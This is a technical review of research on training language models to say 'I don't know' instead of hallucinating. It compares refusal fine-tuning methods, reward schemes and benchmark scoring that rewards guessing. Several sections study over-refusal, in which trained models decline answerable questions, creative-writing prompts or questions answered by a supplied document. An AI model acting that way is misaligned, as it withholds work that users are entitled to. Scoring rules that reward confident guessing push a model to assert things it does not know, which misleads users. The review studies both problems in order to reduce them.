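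This is good evidence that interference causes most of the forgetting, and Kaplan and colleagues find it hard to reconcile with a purely behavioural explanation. It is weaker evidence against Schulman's argument, because the test included only questions that the base model could reliably answer. A model might forget none of those answers and still invent answers to other questions. Kaplan and colleagues largely prevented the forgetting with self-distillation, a penalty that keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy. In their main experiment, this reduced forgetting from about 15 points to 2 while the model still learned the new facts, but the method does not teach the model to decline to answer.

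New facts may also cause errors in ways other than interference. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts.

### Knowledge is a matter of degree

In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on facts that the base model sometimes got right reached 43.6% accuracy, while one trained only on facts that the base model always got right reached 40.5%. The difference came mainly from test questions that the base model sometimes got right. Training on such facts seems to help a model retrieve what it has stored less firmly, although Schulman's argument might suggest training only on facts that the model knows well.

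Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". At its peak, the model trained on these labels answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered about 36% of all test questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, compared with 43% and 57% for the model trained on the true answers. The new labels reduced errors by more than half and right answers by about a sixth.

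### Fitting training answers to the model

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, applied the argument to ordinary assistant data: 3,468 opening prompts and responses from Open Assistant, a crowd-written collection of conversations. These answers often contain many facts, only some of which the model knows. The researchers' main method, Recall Rewrite, therefore checks each claim separately:

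1. GPT-5 mini, a chat model from OpenAI, splits the answer into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge.
2. It writes five questions about each remaining claim, and the base model answers each question twice.
3. The claim counts as known if at least two questions produce a supporting answer and no more than two produce a contradicting one.
4. GPT-5 mini rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

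For the base version of Qwen3-4B, this removed 20.6% of the claims that depended on knowledge and produced 302 refusals. One original answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model gave 27% all ten times, so the rewritten answer omits the figure. Another correctly identified some lyrics as the Beatles' "Dear Prudence". The base model named U2's "Beautiful Day" every time, so the rewritten answer is a refusal.

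Becker and colleagues compared this with three other ways of preparing the answers. FLAME replaces answers to factual prompts with the base model's own. Evidence Rewrite also starts from the base model's answers but keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports. UNITcut starts from the original answers and removes claims that have a low probability under the base model. After fine-tuning, each model described 500 varied entities and wrote biographies of 500 people, and an automatic fact-checker judged the claims.

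| Training answers | Entities declined | Entity claims supported | Biographies declined | Biography claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 76.6% | 4 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 73.0% | 6 | 34.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 80.1% | 6 | 42.3% |
| UNITcut | 0 | 81.2% | 3 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 84.2% | 252 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite made the models' claims more accurate, but the models also made far fewer of them. In the biographies, supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, while unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, judging from the percentages. Another of the study's measures rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but about 50 of the 76.4 points came from refusals, which the measure counts as fully accurate. The method also raised the supported share of OLMo 3 7B's biography claims from 37.3% to 47.3%.

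FLAME's failure shows that a model's own answers don't always match its knowledge. A base model also guesses, and training on its guesses teaches it to guess again. UNITcut made the claims more accurate but produced almost no refusals, so removing unsupported claims from the training answers can reduce errors without teaching a model to decline to answer.

The comparison between methods changes several things at once, so Becker and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. They used the same prompts, kept the 1,777 answers and 302 refusals in the same places, and varied only the share of knowledge-dependent claims in the answers that the model already knew. When it knew all of them, the model declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies. When it knew half, it declined 13, and when it knew none, it declined 4. The share of supported claims was 51.8%, 39.5% and 39.1%, respectively. The same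 refusal examples therefore had very different effects depending on whether the other examples stayed within the model's knowledge. This fits Kang and colleagues' result with random labels, since refusals cannot show a model where its knowledge ends if the other answers also go beyond it. The researchers tested only one model, and the answers with no known claims were also less detailed.

Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage on biographies also depends on having enough refusals in the training data. When the researchers applied the standard Recall Rewrite filter but kept only 100 refusals, the model declined to write 66 biographies instead of 252, and 43.9% of its claims were supported, slightly below UNITcut's share.

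### The cost in needless refusals

Becker and colleagues also used UnknownBench, which mixes answerable questions with ones that have false premises or mention invented things. The table compares Recall Rewrite with training on the original answers. The rates for answerable questions follow from the study's reported precision and recall.

| Type of unanswerable question | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
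|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| Invented concept | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| Noun replaced by an invented one | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

Recall Rewrite roughly doubled the rate at which the model declined answerable questions. The share of all questions it handled correctly rose by 3.8 and 2.6 points on the two sets about invented things and fell by 1.8 points on the set with false premises. The model became much more likely to decline, but only slightly better at choosing when. Some of the extra refusals are justified, because a 4-billion-parameter model will not know the answer to every answerable question. But the model also declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those asked for creative writing, where a missing fact is no reason to refuse.

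Some needless refusals may come from errors in deciding what the base model knows. For 19.2% of the claims that Recall Rewrite removed, none of the base model's answers contradicted the claim. Recall Rewrite also removed the claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596, although nine of the base model's ten answers gave the right year. The questions asked for both the city and the year, and three answers named the wrong city. When errors like these turn a whole answer into a refusal, the new example teaches the model to withhold something it knows.

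## How is a model trained by example to say that it does not know?

Recall Rewrite edits each training answer claim by claim. If a question has one short answer and the model doesn't know it, developers can replace the whole answer with "I don't know", as Kang et al. and Gekhman et al. did in their experiments. Methods differ in how they test the model's knowledge, what they count as known, and what they replace unknown answers with.

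### The common procedure

1. Collect questions with reference answers, often from a trivia set such as TriviaQA.
2. Sample several answers to each question from the model itself.
3. Compute the fraction that are right, known as the expected accuracy.
4. Choose a threshold, τ.
5. If the fraction is at least τ, keep an answer as the training target. This can be the reference answer or one of the model's own right answers. If the fraction is below τ, substitute a refusal.
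6. Fine-tune the model on these pairs with the usual supervised loss.

The table applies this to three questions, with invented counts of right answers and three thresholds that researchers have used.

| Question | Right answers out of 10 | Target if τ = 0.1 | Target if τ = 0.5 | Target if τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was the first US president? | 9 | George Washington | George Washington | I don't know |
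| What field did Lee DuBridge work in? | 3 | Physics | I don't know | I don't know |
| Where was Blaine Willenborg born? | 0 | I don't know | I don't know | I don't know |

A low threshold trains the model to answer questions that it usually gets wrong. Cheng and colleagues use a threshold of 1 in their main setting.

Chance also affects the labels. At τ = 0.1, a question that the model gets right 20% of the time still has about an 11% chance of being labeled with a refusal, because the probability of ten wrong answers is 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107. At τ = 1, a question that it gets right 95% of the time has about a 40% chance. Multiple-choice questions need a different test, since a model guessing among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Researchers often use the probability that the model gives the correct option instead.

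### R-Tuning

In *R-Tuning*, an early version of the procedure, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a base model each question only once, compared its answer with the reference answer, and sorted the questions into a certain set and an uncertain set.

The paper's subtitle is about teaching models to say "I don't know", but its main method trains them to answer every question and then state whether they are sure, instead of declining. Each training example keeps the reference answer and adds a follow-up question about whether the model is sure that it answered from its internal knowledge. The target is "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set, so the model still trains on answers that it did not know.

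R-Tuning-R, the variant that teaches refusal, replaces each answer in the uncertain set with one of 16 phrases, such as "The answer is unknown" and "It is impossible to know". Some of these phrases are false as replies to ordinary factual questions, because they imply that nobody knows the answer, not just the model. When asked where Blaine Willenborg was born, a model trained this way replied that it is not known, although the reference answer is Miami. Later studies often use the name R-Tuning for a version that replaces answers with refusals.

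Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning-R on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of. On the subject areas used in training, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered 44% of the questions and got 87% of those right, which is 38% of all questions right and 6% wrong. The same model fine-tuned on reference answers for every question got 67% right and 33% wrong. On subject areas left out of training, the model trained to refuse got 23% right and 7% wrong, while the model trained only on reference answers got 42% right and 58% wrong. In both cases, refusal training removed most of the errors and a little under half of the right answers.

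The main version also did well on three sets of unanswerable questions. One question, for example, asks about the lifespan of an invented animal called the Leogoteo. The 13-billion-parameter model was unsure about 96% to 98% of the questions, whereas ordinary fine-tuning produced refusals for only 2% to 12%. But a model that was unsure about everything would score 100% on these sets.

It is also unclear how far the labels reflect what one particular model knows. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions, its answers varied more on the uncertain set than on the certain set in 13 of 15 comparisons. The uncertain questions were mostly hard for GPT-3.5 too, so a model could fit many of the labels by learning to recognise hard questions.

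Another variant, R-Tuning-U, identifies uncertain questions without an answer key. It samples ten answers to each question, computes their entropy, and labels the half of the questions with the highest entropy "unsure". Its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the main version's did in all six comparisons on ParaRel, but in only two of six on MMLU.

### Alignment for Honesty

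A binary label doesn't distinguish a question the model gets right once in ten attempts from one it always gets right. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, tested whether finer labels help. They took 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, sampled ten answers to each from the chat version of Llama 2 13B, and set τ at 0.1. Their simplest method, Absolute, follows the common procedure. Two Confidence methods add a phrase to each known answer, such as "I'm about 90% confident", based on how many of the ten samples were right. Multisample keeps all ten samples as separate training examples and replaces each wrong one with a refusal. The DuBridge question would appear three times with the answer and seven times with "I don't know".

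They scored the results by comparing each model before and after training:

prudence = declined / (declined + wrong), over questions the original model did not answer correctly

over-conservativeness = declined / all, over questions the original model answered correctly

honesty = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness)

For example, suppose the original model gets 70 of 100 questions right. After training, it declines 7 of those 70. Of the other 30, it declines 15, gets 10 wrong and gets 5 right. Prudence is then 15/25, or 60%, over-conservativeness is 7/70, or 10%, and honesty is 75%. A model that never declines gets 50% for honesty, so a score of 60% is only 10 points better.

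| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt that permits refusal | 33.8% | 12.5% | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence, in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 74.1% | 73.3% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 75.9% | 68.9% |

Training worked better than a prompt, and the methods that used the fraction of right answers worked better than Absolute. The difference was largest on 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023. The researchers designed these questions to be beyond the model's knowledge. The model declined to answer 34% of them after training with Absolute and 86% after training with Multisample. It declined 87% after training with a version of the Confidence method in which it states a percentage, although that version used the same threshold as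 Absolute.

Multisample's advantage may come partly from a higher effective threshold. A model that learns Multisample's targets for the DuBridge question will give "I don't know" a probability of about 70%. Yang and colleagues tested the models at temperature zero, where the program always picks the most probable token, so this model would normally decline to answer. Absolute, with its threshold of 0.1, trains the same model to answer "physics".

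Another result from the study bears on the label-mismatch argument. The researchers fine-tuned a comparison model on the reference answers to all 8,000 questions, about a quarter of which the original model was unlikely to be able to answer. On 1,000 questions that the original model had answered correctly, the comparison model's accuracy was 87.7%, while the models trained with refusals scored about 96% or 97%.

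### Knowledge probing in Llama 3

*R-Tuning* and *Alignment for Honesty* both start from question sets that people had already compiled. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* documents a version that makes its own questions:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Sample Llama 3's answers to the question without the passage.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the passage as the reference.
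5. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is informative.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal.

The test for informativeness excludes replies that avoid the question, since these are not hallucinations and do not need to be replaced with refusals. Because the answers must also be consistently wrong, Llama 3 would not be trained to refuse a question that it sometimes gets right, like the one about DuBridge.

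Because the passage is the answer key, an error in the pretraining text can produce a wrong label. Meta's developers therefore also collected a limited set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

These methods date from 2023 and 2024. In more recent work, training on refusal examples can be one stage of a longer process. *Abstain-R1* (2026), for instance, fine-tunes a small Qwen chat model on examples of abstention before training it with reinforcement learning.

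### Training on things that do not exist

The common procedure depends on a reliable test of what each model knows. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, avoid that test by asking about invented terms, which no model should know. They argue that training a model on its own mistakes teaches it which facts it doesn't know, whereas training it on invented terms could teach it to recognise when it doesn't know something.

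The HypoTermInstruct dataset contains 31,487 responses to 11,151 questions, some of which pair an invented term with a real one. Researchers searched for each invented term on three search engines and in Dolma, an open collection of pretraining text, and removed any they found, which left 676. They then generated the questions. Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek's R1 and GPT-4o wrote replies to the paired questions in which they explained the real term and said they did not recognise the invented one. Other questions contain only real terms, so a model cannot do well by declining every question.

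To measure the effect of HypoTermInstruct, the researchers compared two training sets of 68,856 examples each. One contained only general instruction data, and in the other, 8,961 HypoTermInstruct examples replaced the same number of general ones. The researchers trained the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B on both sets, with 100 randomly chosen training settings for each of the four models. This gave 400 matched pairs, or 800 runs. The table shows the median differences between the paired runs in percentage points.

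| Starting model | Invented-term test | Accuracy of claims in biographies | MMLU | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma 3 4B base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B chat | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

The paired design makes it unlikely that a lucky choice of settings produced these differences. All the gains in the first two columns are statistically significant, as are the safety losses in the two base models and the MMLU losses in the Llama chat model and the Gemma base model. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel suggest that the examples teach a model to be helpful whenever it is certain, which may weaken its safety refusals. They expect later safety training to repair this, but have not tested whether it does.

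Gemma's large gains came on a test with the same form as the training data but different terms. Biographies are a better test of whether the model learned something general, because they contain no invented terms, and there the gain was always less than one point. One pair of outputs shows the behaviour the researchers hoped for. Both models wrongly described the singer Liam Payne as an actor, then the control model began to invent an acting career while the other stopped. But the researchers chose this example from the pair of runs with the largest difference in score.

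Training on invented terms raised direct refusals about real terms by only 0.1 to 1.8 points, while replies that ignored the real terms fell by 1.7 to 5.2 points. This may be because the examples always explain the real term, so the model learns to decline one part of a question and answer the rest. However, a model can succeed on invented terms by noticing unfamiliar words, so it gets no practice with the harder case, where it recognises a name but does not know the fact it is asked for.

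### Why refusal training overshoots

Methods that train a model on its own mistakes make it refuse more questions that it would otherwise have answered correctly. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) attributes this over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data.

In a static conflict, two questions that look nearly identical to the network get opposite labels. With a threshold of 0.5, a question that the model gets right five times in ten keeps its answer, while a similar one that it gets right four times becomes a refusal. The network has little basis for treating them differently and may apply the refusal to both. To measure this, the researchers compared the network's internal activity at the end of each question. For every refusal example, they found the most similar example that kept its answer:

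conflict rate = (refusal examples whose closest match has a cosine similarity above τₛ) / (all refusal examples)

Even with τₛ at 0.97, they found many conflicts across the models and datasets. They argue that this happens because the probability of the right answer can jump when the internal activity changes only slightly, while certainty changes smoothly. The mathematics does not support such a jump, because the probability they analyse is a smooth function of that activity. But the measured overlap does not depend on this argument, and sampling error near the threshold would also produce some opposite labels.

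A dynamic conflict arises when the model becomes able to answer a question during training but the question is still labelled "I don't know". The example then trains the model to withhold the answer. To look for such questions, Zhu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the answers that it already gave most reliably, a step they call rehearsal training. On MMLU, the chat version of Llama 3 8B then gave the right answer a higher probability than before for 69% of the questions where that probability had started below 0.5.

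That figure overstates the conflict, because a rise in probability from 0.20 to 0.21 counts as an improvement but does not make the answer known. On TriviaQA, where the researchers counted right answers among ten samples, only 12% of the questions below the threshold improved after rehearsal on up to 3,000 examples, and 23% improved with 8,000.

### Removing the conflicting examples

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose is called CRaFT. It chooses the training data in four steps:

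1. Measure how often the model is right on each question and how similar its ten answers are to one another. The similarity serves as a measure of certainty.
2. Carry out rehearsal training and measure again how often the model is right.
3. Among the questions below the threshold, discard those on which the model did not get worse.
4. Keep the most certain questions above the threshold as answer examples, and the least certain of the remaining questions as refusal examples.

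Fine-tuning then starts again from the original model. If rehearsal raised the number of right answers to the DuBridge question from three in ten to four, CRaFT would drop the question from the training set.

Step 4 also tends to exclude questions to which the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, because the model's certainty is high. CRaFT therefore gives the model little practice in declining questions that it would answer confidently but wrongly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truth, so teaching a model to decline such questions may be difficult even without this exclusion.

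A later method estimates what each refusal example will do to the model. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, use gradients, which describe how the loss changes as each weight changes. If the gradients of two examples point in similar directions, a training step on one also lowers the loss on the other. Write g(x) for the gradient of the "I don't know" target on example x, and ḡᵤ and ḡₖ for the averages of that gradient over unknown and known questions. GRAIT keeps the refusal examples with the highest values of

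g(x) · ḡᵤ

which are the ones that do most to teach refusal on unknown questions. It then weights each one in the loss in proportion to

exp[ g(x) · (ḡᵤ − ḡₖ) / 0.05 ]

GRAIT gives a large weight to examples that promote refusal much more on unknown questions than on known ones. Its answer examples are the questions that the model gets right most reliably.

The researchers compared the methods on the chat version of Llama 3 8B. In the table, "plain refusal training" is the common procedure. The methods in the last three rows all used four refusal examples for every answer example.

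| | MMLU: right | MMLU: wrong | MMLU: declined | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong | TriviaQA: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% |
| Plain refusal training | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 56.6% | 28.3% | 15.1% |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 57.8% | 27.7% | 14.5% |
| GRAIT | 50.4% | 6.9% | 42.7% | 55.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |

On TriviaQA, CRaFT produced slightly more right answers and slightly fewer errors than plain refusal training. GRAIT reduced errors there by ten points and right answers by only 1.3 points. But on MMLU, CRaFT reduced errors by 12 points and right answers by 10.6, so nearly half of the extra refusals replaced right answers. In the original CRaFT experiments, which also covered Llama 2 and two other question sets, CRaFT produced fewer right answers than plain refusal training in seven of eight comparisons. GRAIT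 produced fewer in all eight of its own comparisons.

Both papers nevertheless report large improvements, because they use a score that puts a heavy penalty on errors. If C and W are the shares right and wrong after training, and C₀ and W₀ are the shares before, the truthful helpfulness score is

THS = C − W × (C₀ / W₀)

A model that declined questions at random would keep the same ratio of right to wrong answers and score 0. Llama 3 starts with about two right answers for every wrong one on MMLU (C₀/W₀ ≈ 2), so removing one error raises its score as much as gaining two right answers. Plain refusal training scores 20.4, CRaFT 34.0 and GRAIT 36.4. The methods differ less if an error and a lost right answer count as equally bad. Right answers minus wrong answers is then 42.3 for plain refusal training, 43.7 for CRaFT and 43.5 for GRAIT.

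One of GRAIT's own experiments casts doubt on the claim that static conflicts cause over-refusal. The experiment changed only which known questions supplied the answer examples. The model declined to answer 43% of MMLU questions when those examples came from the most reliably known questions, 18% when they came from random known questions, and 11% when they came from the least reliably known ones. The least reliably known questions are the most likely to resemble the refusal examples, so they should have produced the most conflicting labels. Yet with them the model declined least and made the most errors. Conflicting labels seem to make refusal harder to learn rather than cause over-refusal.

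Zhu and colleagues found that the more strongly a refusal example promotes refusal on questions the model can't answer, the more strongly it tends to promote refusal on questions it can answer (a correlation of 0.886). They conclude that choosing and weighting examples can reduce this over-refusal but not eliminate it. The proportion of refusals in the training data may matter too. Four in five examples were refusals, although the original Llama 3 model answered two thirds of the test questions correctly.

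### Questions unlike the training data

If a model has learned to consult its own knowledge, refusal training on one set of questions should help on another. The evidence is mixed. After training on MMLU, GRAIT reduced Llama 3's errors on a separate set of multiple-choice science questions from 19.5% to 8.7%, but right answers also fell, from 80.6% to 70.2%. After training on TriviaQA, the model got 21.9% of the search queries in Natural Questions right and 38.8% wrong. Telling the original model that it could reply "I don't know" produced almost the same share of errors, 38.6%, with 31.1% right. Part of this loss in right answers comes from fine-tuning itself, because training on TriviaQA without any refusals also reduced them to 21.0%.

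*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work that also found poor transfer of abstention between subject areas.

Results can also depend on the order of training. Son and colleagues used CRaFT to train knowledge refusals and another method for safety refusals. When they trained safety refusals first, the model lost much of its general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. When they trained knowledge refusals first, it kept both kinds of refusal without that loss.

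### Models that read retrieved documents

Many chat systems search for documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers. The model then has to decide whether it can answer from either its memory or the documents. Most refusal training uses questions without documents, so it gives the model no practice in making this decision.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested the effect on Qwen2.5-7B. They first identified the questions the model could usually answer from memory, then measured how many of these it declined to answer. Their version of R-Tuning replaces answers with refusals. In-context fine-tuning, the alternative in the table, adds irrelevant documents to the training prompts, but the target is still the answer if the model knows it and a refusal if it does not.

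| Share of known questions declined | No documents | Ten irrelevant documents | One relevant and nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 35.5% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 10.5% | 67.8% | 6.6% |
| In-context fine-tuning | 3.9% | 27.0% | 17.1% |

Irrelevant documents caused over-refusal even in the original model, and R-Tuning nearly doubled it. The model seems to have mistaken unhelpful documents for a gap in its own knowledge. In-context fine-tuning reduced over-refusal and gave the best overall result with irrelevant documents. After this training, the model correctly answered or properly declined 62% of questions, compared with 46% after R-Tuning and 29% for the original model.

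The training had the opposite effect when one document contained the answer. The original model handled 86% of these questions properly, compared with 83% after R-Tuning and 79% after in-context fine-tuning. A model trained to decline when it can't recall an answer may also decline when a document it has been given contains the answer. Zhou and colleagues also trained models on prompts that included relevant documents, always with the right answer as the target. These models never declined, even on questions they got wrong.

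The best results with irrelevant documents came from leaving part of the decision to a program outside the network. The program measures how much the model's answers vary when it has the documents and how much they vary when it doesn't. If the answers are consistent without the documents, the program accepts that answer. It may refuse only when neither the model's own knowledge nor the documents seem reliable. Combined with in-context fine-tuning, this method reduced over-refusal to 17.6% and raised the share of questions handled properly to 73%. With a single cut-off on the model's uncertainty, over-refusal was 46.2% and the share handled properly was 67%.

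## How do rewards push a model towards guessing or declining?

When developers train a model by example, they have to decide beforehand which questions it should decline. In reinforcement learning, they can instead score right answers, wrong answers and refusals. Those scores determine how likely an answer must be to be right for answering to score better on average than refusing.

### The threshold

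Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − k(1 − p)

This is greater than 0, the score for declining, when

p > k / (1 + k)

With no penalty for a wrong answer (k = 0), the threshold is zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns a higher expected reward than declining. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

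Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions, and has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 20% chance on each of the other 40. If it answers everything, it should get 62 right and 38 wrong. If it declines the 40 hard questions, it should get 54 right and 6 wrong.

| Penalty k | Threshold | Score for answering everything | Score for declining the hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
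| 0 | 0% | 62 | 54 |
| 1 | 50% | 24 | 48 |
| 3 | 75% | −52 | 36 |

Without a penalty for errors, the model gains eight points by guessing at the hard questions and loses none for the 32 extra errors. If each error loses more than 0.25 points, the model scores higher by declining the hard questions. At a penalty of 9, answering the easy questions no longer raises its score either.

Developers can also reward declining instead of penalising errors. If a right answer scores r, a refusal d and a wrong answer w, answering scores more on average than declining when the model's chance of being right is above (d − w)/(r − w). With Kang and colleagues' rewards of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, this threshold is 60% if declining scores 0, and 0% if declining scores −3, the same as a wrong answer.

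The formula gives the best policy for a model that can estimate p. If a model's estimate of p is close to 1 for a false answer, the model will give that answer under almost any penalty.

### Tests that give no credit for declining

In the second half of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues apply this reasoning to the tests developers use to compare models. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a refusal always scores 0, while any answer that might be right has an expected score above 0, so declining is never the best response, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10, and its rubric may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair reply that contains invented facts.

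They argue that this helps explain why hallucination survives fine-tuning. Developers choose training methods and models partly by these scores, which favour a model that guesses over one that knows as much but declines when unsure. Adding a few specialised hallucination tests would not change this if the main tests still favoured guessing. They propose changing the main tests to penalise errors, and stating the penalty in each question so that the model can adjust how readily it answers.

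Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four commercial models, using the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. They added a check in which the model answers each question twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows the results when the prompt did not mention scoring. The error rates are calculated from the published scores.

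| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check reduced errors in every model, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for each error, the check improves all four scores.

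Stating the penalty in the prompt helped too. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 without the check scored 0.18 points per question when the prompt gave the scoring rule and 0.05 when it did not. But stating the penalty was not enough at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by declining every question.

The experiment is clearer evidence for penalising errors than for stating the penalty in the prompt. With a penalty of 1, the check raised scores even when the prompt did not mention scoring. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check also raised scores slightly at a penalty of zero, but for that case the researchers had changed the check to pick the better of two answers instead of declining.

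It is also uncertain how much of the guessing in current models comes from benchmarks. The experiment shows how a scoring rule ranks finished systems, but it does not test the larger claim that such rankings influence how developers train models. Schulman's argument about training examples would apply even if nobody published a benchmark. *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes guessing to pretraining and argues that what needs explaining is why models sometimes do not guess. Its account of pretraining is too simple, because the pretraining loss penalises putting high probability on the wrong token. But developers have reduced guessing even though most benchmarks still reward it, so the pressure from benchmarks is not decisive. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors on SimpleQA than its earlier o4-mini, with slightly lower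 accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell an assistant how sure it should be before it answers, so a test that states a confidence threshold is less like ordinary use. The right penalty also depends on the question, since a mistake about an elevator's capacity can do more harm than a mistake about an acronym.

### Giving refusals their own reward

Developers can apply the same scoring during training. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared a two-way reward, which gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, with a three-way reward that gives 0 for declining. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model generates several responses to each question, and training compares each response's reward with the group's average:

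advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a group contains one refusal and three wrong answers. Under the two-way reward, all four score −1, so the model learns nothing from them. A refusal can never score above average under this reward. Under the three-way reward, the mean is −0.75, so the refusal is above average and becomes more likely. If one of the wrong answers had been right, the mean would be −0.25 and the refusal would still be above average. Under the three-way reward, a refusal becomes more likely whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, which matches the 50% threshold.

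The researchers trained the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives Llama's average results without retrieved documents. The "refusal examples" row shows results for their version of R-Tuning, which trains the model to answer "I don't know" to a question if all 256 sampled answers were wrong.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
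|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Refusal examples | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The two-way reward raised accuracy and eliminated refusals. The three-way reward cut the original model's errors by more than half and lowered its share of right answers by only about one percentage point. The model trained on refusal examples declined almost as often as the one trained with the three-way reward, but it got far fewer questions right and more wrong. The three-way reward therefore made the model better at choosing which questions to decline. Qwen gave nearly twice as many right answers with the three-way reward as with refusal examples, at a similar error rate.

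The difference was larger on GSM8K, a set of school math problems unlike the training questions. The model trained on refusal examples declined 91% of the problems. The model trained with the three-way reward declined 3% and got 85% right, slightly more than before training.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining, which changes the threshold. These results are for Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents.

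| Reward for declining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model declined more often as the threshold rose, as the formula predicts. When the threshold went from 50% to 75%, refusals rose by 9.7 percentage points, while right answers fell by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6. If the new refusals replaced those answers, the model had been getting about 63% of these questions right, which is between the two thresholds, as expected. When the threshold went from 25% to 50%, only about 13% of the lost answers had been right. That is below 25%, so the model had been answering some questions that it should have declined even at the lower threshold.

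Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for declining is best, but they judge the models by right answers minus wrong ones, the same scoring that this reward uses. If an error is considered three times as bad as a right answer is good, the model trained with +0.5 for declining would be better.

They also tried giving +1 for a refusal when the original model had failed a question in all 256 samples. Adding this to the three-way reward lowered the score from 37.2 to 32.7. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned, which Zhu and colleagues had described for training by example. The plain three-way reward avoids this problem because each comparison uses the model's current responses.

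### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of setting one threshold during training, developers can teach a model to report its chance of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give each answer with a confidence q between 0 and 1. They call the method RLCR, and its reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probability forecasts. If the answer's chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest when q = p, and it is then p². The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer with an accurate confidence. An answer with a 20% chance of being right earns an average of 0.04 if the model states 20% confidence, but −0.6 if it states 100%.

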